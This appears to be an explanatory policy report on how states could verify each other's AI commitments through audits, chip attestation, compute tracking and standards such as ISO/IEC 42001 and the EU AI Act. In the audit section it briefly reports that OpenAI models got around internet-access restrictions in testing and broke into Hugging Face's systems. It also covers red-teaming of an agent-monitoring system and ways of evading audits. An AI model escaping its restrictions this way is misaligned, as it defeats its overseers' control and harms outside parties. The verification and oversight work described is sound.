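# Auditable AI Governance and Secure Hardware Standards as Tools for International Cooperation

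## Why countries need checks on AI that others can rely on

Auditable AI governance and secure hardware standards are two proposed tools for countries to check each other's promises about artificial intelligence without handing over secrets. Suppose state A announces that, before releasing any new model, its AI developers test whether it could help build biological weapons. State B is willing to impose the same rule at home, but it cannot take A's word, because if A is lying, B has slowed its own companies for nothing. B could ask to send inspectors into A's laboratories, but A will probably refuse, because a visit that confirmed the tests could also expose A's training methods, its military customers and the model itself.

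*Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) calls this the assurance dilemma. Its example is an interview in which US Vice President JD Vance was asked whether the United States would consider pausing work on frontier AI, the most capable systems, if the risks became intolerable. Vance said he did not know, partly because China might not pause too.

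The United States and China have begun to make each other promises about AI. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). In November Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) points out that a week later neither side had explained how that would work.

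The Shenzhen promise may be among the hardest to check. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) concluded that even under deliberately pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics, states could verify many kinds of AI agreement within a few years of serious effort, including rules on what happens in data centers. They were much less optimistic about detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons, where they expect severe political obstacles, so the promises that are easiest for leaders to announce may be harder to verify than others.

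Verification here means that one party can vouch for what another party has done. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, adds that the check must not compromise the security of the AI system or its owner's proprietary information, which is what makes the task difficult.

Verification needs something definite to check. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by American, Chinese and other researchers, examines how governance goals can become concrete, checkable claims. For example, a commitment to start no training run above 10<sup>25</sup> operations without a safety review gives an inspector a quantity to measure and a record to ask for, unlike a general commitment to develop AI responsibly.

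Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (single steps of computer arithmetic) counts as a potential systemic risk, and its developer takes on extra duties. But the developer itself reports how much computation it used. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) examined the EU Act, a 2023 US executive order revoked in January 2025, and Britain's voluntary testing scheme, and found that all three relied on self-reported figures, with no independent technical way to confirm them. A foreign government that relies on such a rule therefore has to trust the company's figures.

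### Audits, standards and certificates

Other industries have long dealt with versions of this problem, and most of the vocabulary comes from them. A governance model is the set of rules, roles, records and checks that an AI developer or a state uses to manage AI risk. ("Model" here does not mean an AI system.) In an audit, an independent party uses evidence to check stated claims against stated criteria.

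*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues against simply making companies publish everything, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and outsiders would need expert help to interpret them even if they were public. An auditor can avoid both problems by examining the private material and publishing only a conclusion. How far anyone should believe that conclusion depends on how much the auditor saw and how much the auditor had to take on trust. The paper therefore proposes assurance levels, which grade how much confidence an audit's findings deserve.

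Audit criteria often come from a standard, a written set of requirements that many organisations share. BSI, the British standards body, counts three kinds of check against a standard as conformity assessment: a company checks itself (first party), a customer checks its supplier (second party), or an independent body does the checking (third party). Only third-party assessment leads to certification, which ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, defines as written assurance from an independent body that a product, service or system meets specific requirements. Accreditation is an accreditation body's formal recognition that a certifier is fit to issue certificates. States can agree to accept each other's test results and certificates, which ISO's *Conformity assessment* calls mutual recognition.

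Discussions of AI often confuse standards for an organisation's management with standards for a product. ISO 9001, the best-known management standard, covers how a company runs its work to maintain quality, so two factories can both hold the certificate and make goods of quite different quality. A product standard sets requirements for the product itself, such as which attacks a chip must withstand.

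A management certificate could show state B that state A's developer has a testing procedure and a named person responsible for it, but not whether a particular released model went through that procedure. A product certificate could show that a chip resists certain kinds of tampering, but not what A computes on it. Neither certificate can replace the other, which is one reason to consider audits and hardware together.

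### What "secure by design" means

A product is secure by design if its maker takes responsibility for security from the first specification, rather than leaving users to add it later. The term's current meaning in international policy comes mainly from *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk*, guidance that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued with partner agencies. The phrase was in use before 2023, and Atsuo Suzuki, who headed Japan's national cybersecurity centre, said in CISA's announcement of the revised guidance that the concept was already part of Japan's strategy.

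CISA published the first version of its guidance on secure products in April 2023 with the FBI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity authorities of Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand. It released an expanded version on 16 October (CISA, 2023), joined by eight more agencies from the Czech Republic, Israel, Japan, Norway, Singapore, South Korea and the Organization of American States. No Chinese agency signed either version. The guidance is evidence that friendly governments can agree on what secure products look like, which is easier than getting rivals to agree.

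The document responded to a complaint that software makers shipped products, waited for someone to find the holes, and left customers to install the fixes at their own expense. CISA tied it to the 2023 US National Cybersecurity Strategy, which held that end users bear too much of the security burden. The agencies want manufacturers to bear it instead, and their advice follows three principles: manufacturers should take ownership of customers' security outcomes, embrace radical transparency and accountability, and lead from the top.

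Manufacturers should identify likely threats before they design a product, choose programming languages that eliminate common types of flaws, and stop shipping products with default passwords. Secure settings should be on by default at no extra charge, just as seatbelts come standard in cars. Companies should also publish evidence that they have taken these steps, so outsiders can examine it, and describe which secure-development practices they have followed. The agencies apply the same principles to makers of AI systems, though they say some practices may need to change. They concede that products built this way will still have vulnerabilities.

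The agencies wrote this as advice for software, with no test or certificate. The reasoning also applies fairly strongly to chips, because a software company can add a forgotten protection through an update, but nobody can add a missing circuit to a chip that has left the factory.

### Attestation, with a small example

One protection that designers can build in early is attestation, in which a device signs a report of its identity and the code it is running. Suppose state B wants to check state A's promise that the AI chips in one of its data centers run an agreed version of their firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls a chip.

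1. The chip's maker publishes a reference value, which is the hash of the approved firmware. A hash is a short fingerprint that a standard formula computes from a file of any length. Even a tiny change to the file produces an unrelated fingerprint. With the common formula SHA-256, the word "hello" gives a value starting 2cf24dba, and "Hello" gives one starting 185f8db3.

2. When the chip starts, a small protected component computes the hash of the firmware it is about to run.

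3. The chip signs that hash with a private key that never leaves it. A digital signature is a number that only the holder of the private key can produce, but that anyone with the matching public key can check.

4. B's verifier checks the signature and then compares the hash with the reference value.

If *F* is the firmware on the chip, *H* the hash formula and *r* the reference value, the chip sends *h* = *H*(*F*) with a signature on *h*. The verifier accepts only if the signature is valid and *h* = *r*. Protocols used in practice also guard against a chip replaying an old report. B learns that the chip is running the approved firmware without learning anything about the data or models that A processes with it. This makes the method attractive to two parties that want to keep secrets from each other.

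The example also shows that attestation still depends on trust. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues define the common vocabulary for attestation in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, written for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. They compare one version of the process to a passport, which a border officer accepts because the officer trusts the authority that issued it. With chips, the trusted party is usually the manufacturer, which vouches that the signing key is inside a genuine device and that the device measures its firmware accurately. Everything else relies on a part that engineers call the root of trust, and no report from the chip can establish that this part is sound.

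With attestation, B relies on the chip maker's word instead of A's, backed by whatever inspection of the chip B can arrange. This helps if B has more reason to believe the maker than to believe A, but it doesn't help much if the maker answers to A's government. A matching hash doesn't show whether the approved firmware is any good, so B has to read the code before it accepts the reference value.

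### Why computing hardware is a natural place to check

An AI system needs data, algorithms and computing power, or "compute". People can copy data and algorithms in moments and hide them on a drive, but chips are physical objects that somebody has to manufacture, ship, house, power and cool.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board makes the case in more detail. Frontier AI requires compute, and the amount used to train the largest models has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Large clusters are hard to hide. A government can deny someone chips, but it can hardly deny them an algorithm already in circulation. Inspectors can also measure compute by counting chips or the operations per second those chips can perform. Very few firms make the chips, and one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced ones.

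The bottlenecks extend beyond TSMC. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and that only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Anyone tracking new chips from the factory onwards therefore has only a handful of sites to watch.

Finding the chips that already exist is harder. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them (78 percent) to the companies that own them. Knowing who owns the chips does not always reveal where they are. Epoch's catalogue of large data centers, which includes only sites that public sources can confirm, accounted for 15 percent of the chips. Satellites reliably detect facilities that draw more than about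 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. If dangerous systems come to need less compute, Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail before other parts of a control regime do.

Even a perfect count of A's chips would give B only an upper limit on what A could have computed. Nuclear inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium and tell reactor fuel from weapons material. Computations leave no such physical trace, as Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse point out, so an inspector looking at a rack of chips cannot see whether they have been doing permitted or forbidden work. AI inspectors also lack an equivalent of "breakout time", the estimate of how quickly a state could produce enough material for a bomb, which nuclear inspectors use to decide how often to visit. To learn what A did compute, B needs either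 evidence from the machines or people with access to the records.

Experts agree little on how much hardware can contribute to these checks. The UN Scientific Advisory Board found that the most optimistic experts expected hardware checks that work between states to take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while others thought such checks were impossible. Ansari also worries about timing, citing estimates that the more ambitious on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. By then, chip production might be less concentrated.

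There are four main proposals for how states could check each other's AI promises. The first is auditing, which would give independent experts confidential access to AI companies and have them publish graded conclusions. The second would start from the security functions chips already have, such as attestation, and the existing standards for testing them. The third, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs), would add a secure module to each chip that could enforce rules agreed by several states or prove that they were being followed. The fourth would leave the chip alone and use instruments outside it to measure things like power use and network traffic. A separate group of critics rejects all controls built into chips, whoever writes the rules.

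## The case for independent audits of AI developers

Many of the promises governments want from AI developers concern how a company behaves: whether it tested a model before release, who could overrule the testers, and what it did when its own systems misbehaved. The evidence is in logs, meeting notes and employees' memories. Those who favor starting with audits want qualified outsiders to go into companies and examine it. They add that companies already show confidential material to financial auditors, prospective buyers and product-testing laboratories under controlled terms.

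Brundage and colleagues make the fullest case for independent audits. They argue that auditors should verify a frontier developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its practices against relevant standards. Several contributors work at organisations that do this kind of assessment, including Apollo Research and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. They therefore have a stake in whether such audits are adopted, but they also know first-hand what current assessments miss.

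They argue for auditing whole companies mainly because a narrower check can be accurate and still mislead, a problem they call an abstraction error. An auditor might test the safer flagship model while the company runs a riskier one internally. The company might relax a filter the day after the test. A chatbot that refuses a harmful request might still help with it if other software splits the request into innocent-looking steps. A company might also guard its public service well but leave its stored models exposed.

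In 2026, OpenAI models got around restrictions on internet access during internal testing and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of a finished model just before release could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Counting OpenAI's chips or checking their firmware probably wouldn't have caught it either, since the company was running its own models on its own machines.

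### What makes a promise auditable

Suppose a developer promises, "We protect our model weights." Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. No auditor could check a promise this vague, because a company whose weights had been stolen could still say it had tried to protect them.

Auditors can check a promise only if it makes a claim that could turn out to be false, such as "every transfer of these weights out of approved storage had prior approval from two named officers." Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building whole assessments around safety claims that the developer states and the evaluators try to verify or falsify.

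The auditor also needs a stated criterion for passing that specifies, for example, whether the rule covers backups or copies held by a cloud provider. Criteria can come from laws, international standards, industry practice or the company's own policies, but Brundage and colleagues concede that nobody has yet produced a detailed set that everyone accepts. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) found that the few existing frameworks differ in scope, metrics and method, so two competent auditors could examine the same storage system and disagree about whether it passed.

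Critics warn that a company that chooses its own criterion can choose one it already meets. In *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) argue that internal audits easily become "safety-washing", in which weak precautions pass for serious ones, and that standards written by industry lack credibility and undermine other efforts. Outside auditors don't automatically solve the problem. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) found that New York City's bias audit law gave auditors an incentive to be only as independent as its text required, even if that wasn't enough to keep audits honest.

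Manheim and colleagues want a standing board, independent of the industry, to write and revise audit standards, as comparable bodies do in aviation, nuclear energy and accounting. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body, an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of US public companies. It could inspect audits and revoke credentials, and several governments could appoint its members. The critics and the advocates disagree less than their language suggests, and mainly about what to do until such a body exists. Manheim and colleagues think current approaches can do active harm, while Brundage and colleagues think even a limited audit is better evidence than a company's assessment of itself.

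An audit can become a checklist even when its criteria are good. If a rule demands two approvals, for example, busy officers may approve everything without reading it. Brundage and colleagues borrow a remedy from penetration testing, in which a company hires people to break into its systems. They want auditors to attack systems as well as inspect them, to choose their own methods, and to widen the investigation when they find something odd. This freedom makes audits harder to compare, so they also want auditors to follow a standard sequence of steps and to document their evidence and reasoning well enough for another auditor with the same access to repeat the work. Repeatability should matter a lot to a foreign government, which could ask for a second audit by people it trusts more.

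The best evidence is a record the company made at the time, before it knew what an auditor would ask, especially if the company can't rewrite it later. Jin, Zhang and colleagues built a system (*Trusting What You Cannot See*, 2026) that commits to hashes of intermediate results while a model trains, so that a customer can later pick random pieces to recheck without seeing the weights.

Companies fight most over how much access an auditor needs. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied their size, the number of queries they could make, and how deeply they could inspect the audited model. Extra queries and a larger auditor helped more than deeper access in estimating how differently a model treated two groups of people. But access to the model's inner layers was decisive in detecting whether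 a developer had swapped in the model's answer to some other query.

Both experiments tested audits of small classifiers, so the exact trade-offs may not carry over to frontier systems. Still, the results suggest that a company could sometimes offer auditors more queries instead of access to its model's internals, but that this substitution works badly when the auditor suspects cheating.

Auditors can't check the promise about weights through access to the model alone, because keeping that promise depends on people and procedures. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluators, sets conditions for access to AI systems, data and documents. But according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), it doesn't require access to the development process, the underlying code or the people who built the system.

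A company may also refuse to give auditors access. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses a four-point rating scale that gives the whole system the lowest grade if access is inadequate at any stage. A system that auditors examined and found deficient gets a higher grade. Brundage and colleagues similarly propose that auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company withholds something without good reason.

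### Who pays the auditor

An auditor must be competent and independent, and both are hard to achieve in a field with few experts and few clients. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the companies they audit, keep auditing separate from consulting, and impose waiting periods on people who move between auditors and the companies they audit. They point to Enron and Wirecard as examples of what happens when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. Other fields treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10 or 15 percent of an audit firm's fees, but there are so few frontier AI developers that a specialist firm could hardly stay below that threshold.

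The usual objection is that the audited company pays for the audit. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a partnership with the consultancy Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic acknowledged in the announcement that there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation, and no standard for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better.

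Regulating how auditors are paid would partly address the conflict of interest. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, says evaluators should accept no reward that depends on their findings, have no other significant business with the companies they evaluate, and keep full editorial control. Brundage and colleagues don't think neutral payment terms are enough, because an auditor may still hope for the next contract. They wanted to see progress by the end of 2026 towards other ways of paying auditors, but the Accenture arrangement suggests that the industry has made little.

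### When a finding expires

Audits also become outdated. Brundage and colleagues accept that a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and Manheim and colleagues make a similar point about audit criteria. In their example, an audit standard written for ChatGPT as first released would have been completely insufficient by the end of 2023, after OpenAI replaced the underlying model and added support for images.

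The proposed remedy is to attach conditions to each finding, such as the model version and safety settings the auditor examined, and to downgrade the certificate automatically when one of them changes. Auditors would review areas that change slowly, such as governance, once or twice a year and again after a new release or a serious incident. Software would monitor the settings that change daily. Aviation certificates already work somewhat like this, since an organisation must seek an amendment when it changes in ways that no longer meet the requirements. But experts have not agreed on how large a change to an AI system should trigger a new review.

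With all these parts in place, the promise about weights might look like this:

| Part | Auditable version |
|---|---|
| Claim | Every transfer of model M's weights out of approved storage between January and June had prior approval from two named officers. |
| Criterion | Both approvals predate the transfer. The rule covers backups, test versions and copies at cloud providers. No single employee can switch off the log. |
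| Evidence | An inventory of all copies, the storage system's access settings, transfer logs and approvals written at the time, incident reports, and interviews with the staff who run the storage. |
| Test | Auditors match a random sample of transfers to their approvals. Hired attackers with an ordinary employee's password try to copy a decoy file. |
| Expiry | The finding lapses after six months, or immediately if the company moves the weights, changes who can approve transfers, or suffers a break-in. |

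Auditors can calculate how likely the sampling test is to detect unapproved transfers. If a fraction *p* of the logged transfers lacked approval, a random sample of *n* from a long log contains at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Checking 59 transfers gives a 95 percent chance of catching a company that skipped approval 5 percent of the time, but only a 45 percent chance if it skipped approval 1 percent of the time.

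Neither figure covers a transfer that was never logged. Brundage and colleagues give the example of someone taking weights out of a data center on a USB stick. The decoy test and the interviews help with that case, but they can't rule it out.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4. Auditors mainly look for mistakes and negligence at the two lower levels, and also try to catch deliberate deception at the two higher ones.

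AAL-1, or limited assurance, takes from a few weeks to a few months and might cost $300,000 to $600,000, though the cost figures are very uncertain. A small team tests one AI system through its API, the interface that lets other software query it. The team can try several versions, switch safety filters on and off, read a limited set of internal documents and interview key staff. It largely accepts the company's statements without verifying them, including those about how the model was trained. A typical conclusion would be that in three weeks of testing the auditors found no evidence that the system could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. For the promise about weights, AAL-1 could establish little more than that the company has a written two-officer rule.

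An AAL-2 audit, which provides moderate assurance, takes at least several months and costs perhaps $1 million or more. Auditors get partial access to the internals of key systems, samples of training and testing logs, records of how the company used its computing power, and interviews across its safety, security, policy and product teams. They rerun some of the company's tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. They still assume that their samples are representative and that nobody is actively deceiving them. They might report that they reproduced the company's tests of dangerous capabilities and that the company followed its own release procedure for a given model. The sampling test in the table belongs at this level.

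At AAL-3 (high assurance), the lead auditor stays for years. Auditors have full access to every model and to the training data, can examine any system or decision, and review major training runs and releases as they happen. They could report that no undisclosed training run exceeded an agreed size. They would still have to trust that the monitoring equipment works, that nobody tampered with the hardware before it arrived, and that at least one auditor is honest and competent. Brundage and colleagues say that someone who believed the company would cheat whenever it could wouldn't rely on AAL-3 when the stakes were very high.

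AAL-4, very high assurance, is for that sceptic. Several teams that share no tools or staff would work continuously, make unannounced inspections and offer rewards to whistleblowers. They would also use signed evidence from the hardware and take sample chips apart to look for tampering. Their conclusions should hold even against a well-funded company determined to cheat, unless it found an unforeseen method of evasion or a flaw in well-studied cryptography. The paper calls this level "treaty-grade" and says that cooperation between the United States and China on basic safety standards may need it. An AAL-3 or AAL-4 audit could cost several million dollars a year.

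They recommend a much more modest standard, with AAL-1 as a floor for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers, which could mean those that came within three months of the state of the art during the previous year. In January 2026 they judged AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible, but thought that with prompt investment AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year.

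The main obstacle to the higher levels is the difficulty of proving that nothing is missing. An auditor can check a document but can't easily show that no other document exists, and a small hidden change, such as switching off one safety feature, can matter a great deal. One approach is to account for all of a company's computing power, so that little is left for secret work. But the detailed records this requires are among the things companies most want to protect. Zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement about secret data without revealing the data, could in principle resolve this conflict, but they are still far too slow. Jin and colleagues cite up to 15 minutes of extra computation per token (roughly a word or part of one) for a model with 13 billion parameters. Any method also has to keep working after the first inspection, because a company could comply at first and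 cheat later.

A rival government is likely to resemble the sceptic whom even AAL-3 does not satisfy. Audits at AAL-1 and AAL-2 should therefore help a government supervise its own companies or deal with an ally, but they offer much less to a government that expects to be cheated. The most important pair of rivals is the United States and China, and Brundage and colleagues name China as the most notable country that produces a lot of frontier AI but lags on independent assessment. They also say that they largely had Western countries in mind.

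### What auditors did in 2026

Several outside teams went into AI companies in 2026. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents working inside the company, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) calls this the first embedded assessment, meaning one in which evaluators get roughly an employee's access to systems, staff and documents.

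The next test, after the Hugging Face break-in, took place under worse conditions. METR and the research group Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers had six days and seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything non-public from their report. Charnock and colleagues add that the investigators had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

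METR's longest engagement, at Anthropic, ran from 12 August to 29 October with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. To assess whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, the team reviewed test results for released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at roughly twice its earlier pace, with results from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method.

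Readers outside the company can check only part of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to say how much they relied on redacted material. A foreign government reading the report must therefore trust METR instead of Anthropic for much of the reasoning, just as with attestation it must trust a chip's maker instead of its owner.

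METR showed some willingness to disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. A company that only wanted a flattering audit would not have welcomed that judgment, so the review is modest evidence against the charge of safety-washing.

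The autumn engagement probably falls between AAL-1 and AAL-2 by the standards of Brundage and colleagues. It was long enough for AAL-2 and included interviews, but Lorica notes that METR lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models. The engagement also had a narrower scope than the company's safety practices as a whole.

Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Сизов (2026) describes the terms in a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto publication and can demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may say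 publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

OpenAI has moved more cautiously. It signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November, but Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the agreements fall short of chief executive Sam Altman's September pledge to give evaluators employee-level access.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. Gyges considers METR too small and too close to the industry, since by METR's own account some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and it shares a building with some of them. Gyges also objects that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has over it.

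The first two complaints can be at least partly remedied. AI companies could bring in several evaluation organisations instead of one, as the AI Evaluator Forum requests in its letter, and Brundage and colleagues propose limiting people who recently left an AI company to narrow technical roles. The auditors' lack of authority is harder to fix. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a way to escalate serious unresolved concerns to the company's board and eventually to a government body. These measures would help, but a company that admits auditors voluntarily can still dismiss them unless a law or treaty requires it to keep them.

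## The standards and laws auditors can already use

Illinois has passed a law that will require the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028, but the law's main duties have not yet taken effect. For now, auditors can test against an international management standard, the EU's rules, California's law, a questionnaire agreed by the G7 countries, and China's filing system. From January 2027, they can also use New York's law. None of these was designed to help rival states check each other, so the evidence they produce is not tailored to that purpose.

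### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO and its sister body, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), published the first management standard for AI in December 2023. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), usually known by its number, 42001, applies to any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI, whatever its size. Its requirements fill seven clauses, and each leaves records that an auditor can ask for:

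- Clause 4 (context): a written scope, stating which activities the management system covers.
- Clause 5 (leadership): an AI policy from top management, and people assigned to carry it out.
- Clause 6 (planning): criteria for acceptable risk, a risk assessment, a plan for treating the risks, and an assessment of effects on individuals and society.
- Clause 7 (support): resources, staff competence and control of documents.
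- Clause 8 (operation): risk and impact assessments carried out as the work goes on.
- Clause 9 (performance evaluation): monitoring results, internal audits and management reviews.
- Clause 10 (improvement): failures to meet the requirements, and what the organisation did about them.

An annex adds a list of controls, or measures to manage a risk. The organisation goes through the list in a "statement of applicability", recording the controls it needs and its reasons for including or excluding each one. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, describes this statement as the auditor's main starting point.

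The organisation makes most of the important choices itself. It must have criteria that separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones, but ISO/IEC lets it choose them. It also sets the boundary of the system, so a certificate may cover only one division of a larger company.

To check the promise to protect model weights, an auditor looks for as many approvals of each transfer as the company's own procedure requires. A company that requires two officers to approve a transfer and a company that requires one can earn the same certificate, provided each can justify its choice and shows that staff follow it.

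Like other management certificates, an ISO 42001 certificate is decent evidence of a working routine but very weak evidence that a particular model is safe. ISO describes 42001 as a way of managing risks across an organisation "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications". The standard includes a note that controls may not always have their intended effect.

A frontier developer will probably replace its main model several times before its certificate expires. Sensiba's *ISO/IEC 42001*, a guide for companies seeking certification, describes a certificate that is valid for three years, with a surveillance audit in each of the first two. In the two-stage certification audit, the auditor first reviews the documents and the design of the system, then assesses controls and business processes.

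### Who may issue the certificate

In July 2025, a year and a half after 42001 came out, ISO/IEC published the first companion standard for its certifiers, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification* (2025), or 42006. It adds AI-specific requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. Accreditation bodies can use 42006 to judge certifiers.

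The requirements address some weaknesses that critics find in AI audits. The ISO/IEC standard includes rules on conflicts of interest, auditors' technical competence, and when a certifier should suspend a certificate or narrow its scope. A binding annex governs how long an audit must take, which makes it harder for certifiers to compete by offering quick, cheap audits. The British edition, BSI's *Information technology* (2025), says it sets specific competence criteria because the market is new.

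A company can pick a certifier that no accreditation body has examined. *ISO standard offers AI Management System template*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, advises companies to check that a certifier is registered with the national accreditation body. A foreign government should make the same check before giving a certificate any weight.

ISO/IEC 42006 makes certifiers more competent and consistent, but they still examine a management system. ISO also allows 42006 to be used within wider schemes that certify AI products under ISO/IEC 17065. That route may be more promising for states that care about particular models, but someone would first have to write the product requirements.

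### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The EU AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. The Act gave the European Commission power to enforce these duties from 2 August 2026, and gave developers until 2 August 2027 to bring older models into compliance. Every developer must prepare technical documentation, which the Commission's AI Office can request, and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of models above the 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP threshold must also evaluate those models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and secure both the models and the equipment they run on.

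A voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 turns those duties into something closer to audit criteria. Companies that sign its safety chapter write a framework for handling systemic risk. Before releasing a model, they send the AI Office a report with their evaluation results and reasons for considering the risk acceptable. They also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified. Deadlines for reporting incidents range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms.

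Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, rather than rely on the developer's account. It can also demand access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. On paper, these inspection powers are stronger than any American state has given itself. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

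Much of this evidence stays confidential. Companies publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports only where that helps to assess or reduce systemic risk. But the Act allows the Commission to share confidential information with regulators outside the EU if an agreement between them protects it adequately. This could be important for cooperation between allies.

The standards behind the Act are less advanced. A harmonised standard is a European standard whose reference the Commission has published in the EU's Official Journal, and a company that follows one is legally presumed to comply with the parts of the law it covers. European standards bodies missed their original 2025 deadline for the standards on high-risk AI systems, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, partly for that reason. The Act lets developers of general-purpose models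 rely on the code until a harmonised standard is published.

The European committee CEN approved 42001 as a European standard on 13 March 2026, but this doesn't make it a harmonised standard under the Act. CEN and its partner CENELEC adopted the international text unchanged. ISO/IEC wrote that text for organisations everywhere, and it has no annex matching its clauses to the EU's legal duties, so a company could hold a 42001 certificate and still fail to comply with the Act.

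### Three American state laws

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027, though Illinois delays its heaviest duties by another year. All three laws place their main duties on "large frontier developers", which have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

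The laws require large developers to produce four main kinds of evidence. Developers must publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risk and a transparency report with each new model. They must regularly send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of risks from models they use internally. They must also report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in the other two states.

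Companies may redact what they publish. New York's original bill would have let the attorney general read the unredacted safety protocol, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The amended law, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, instead requires developers to describe and justify each redaction as far as they safely can, and to keep the redacted material for five years.

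In New York and Illinois, the theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury, or the much larger harms that the laws call catastrophic. So if a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model, the developer might not have to report it under these laws.

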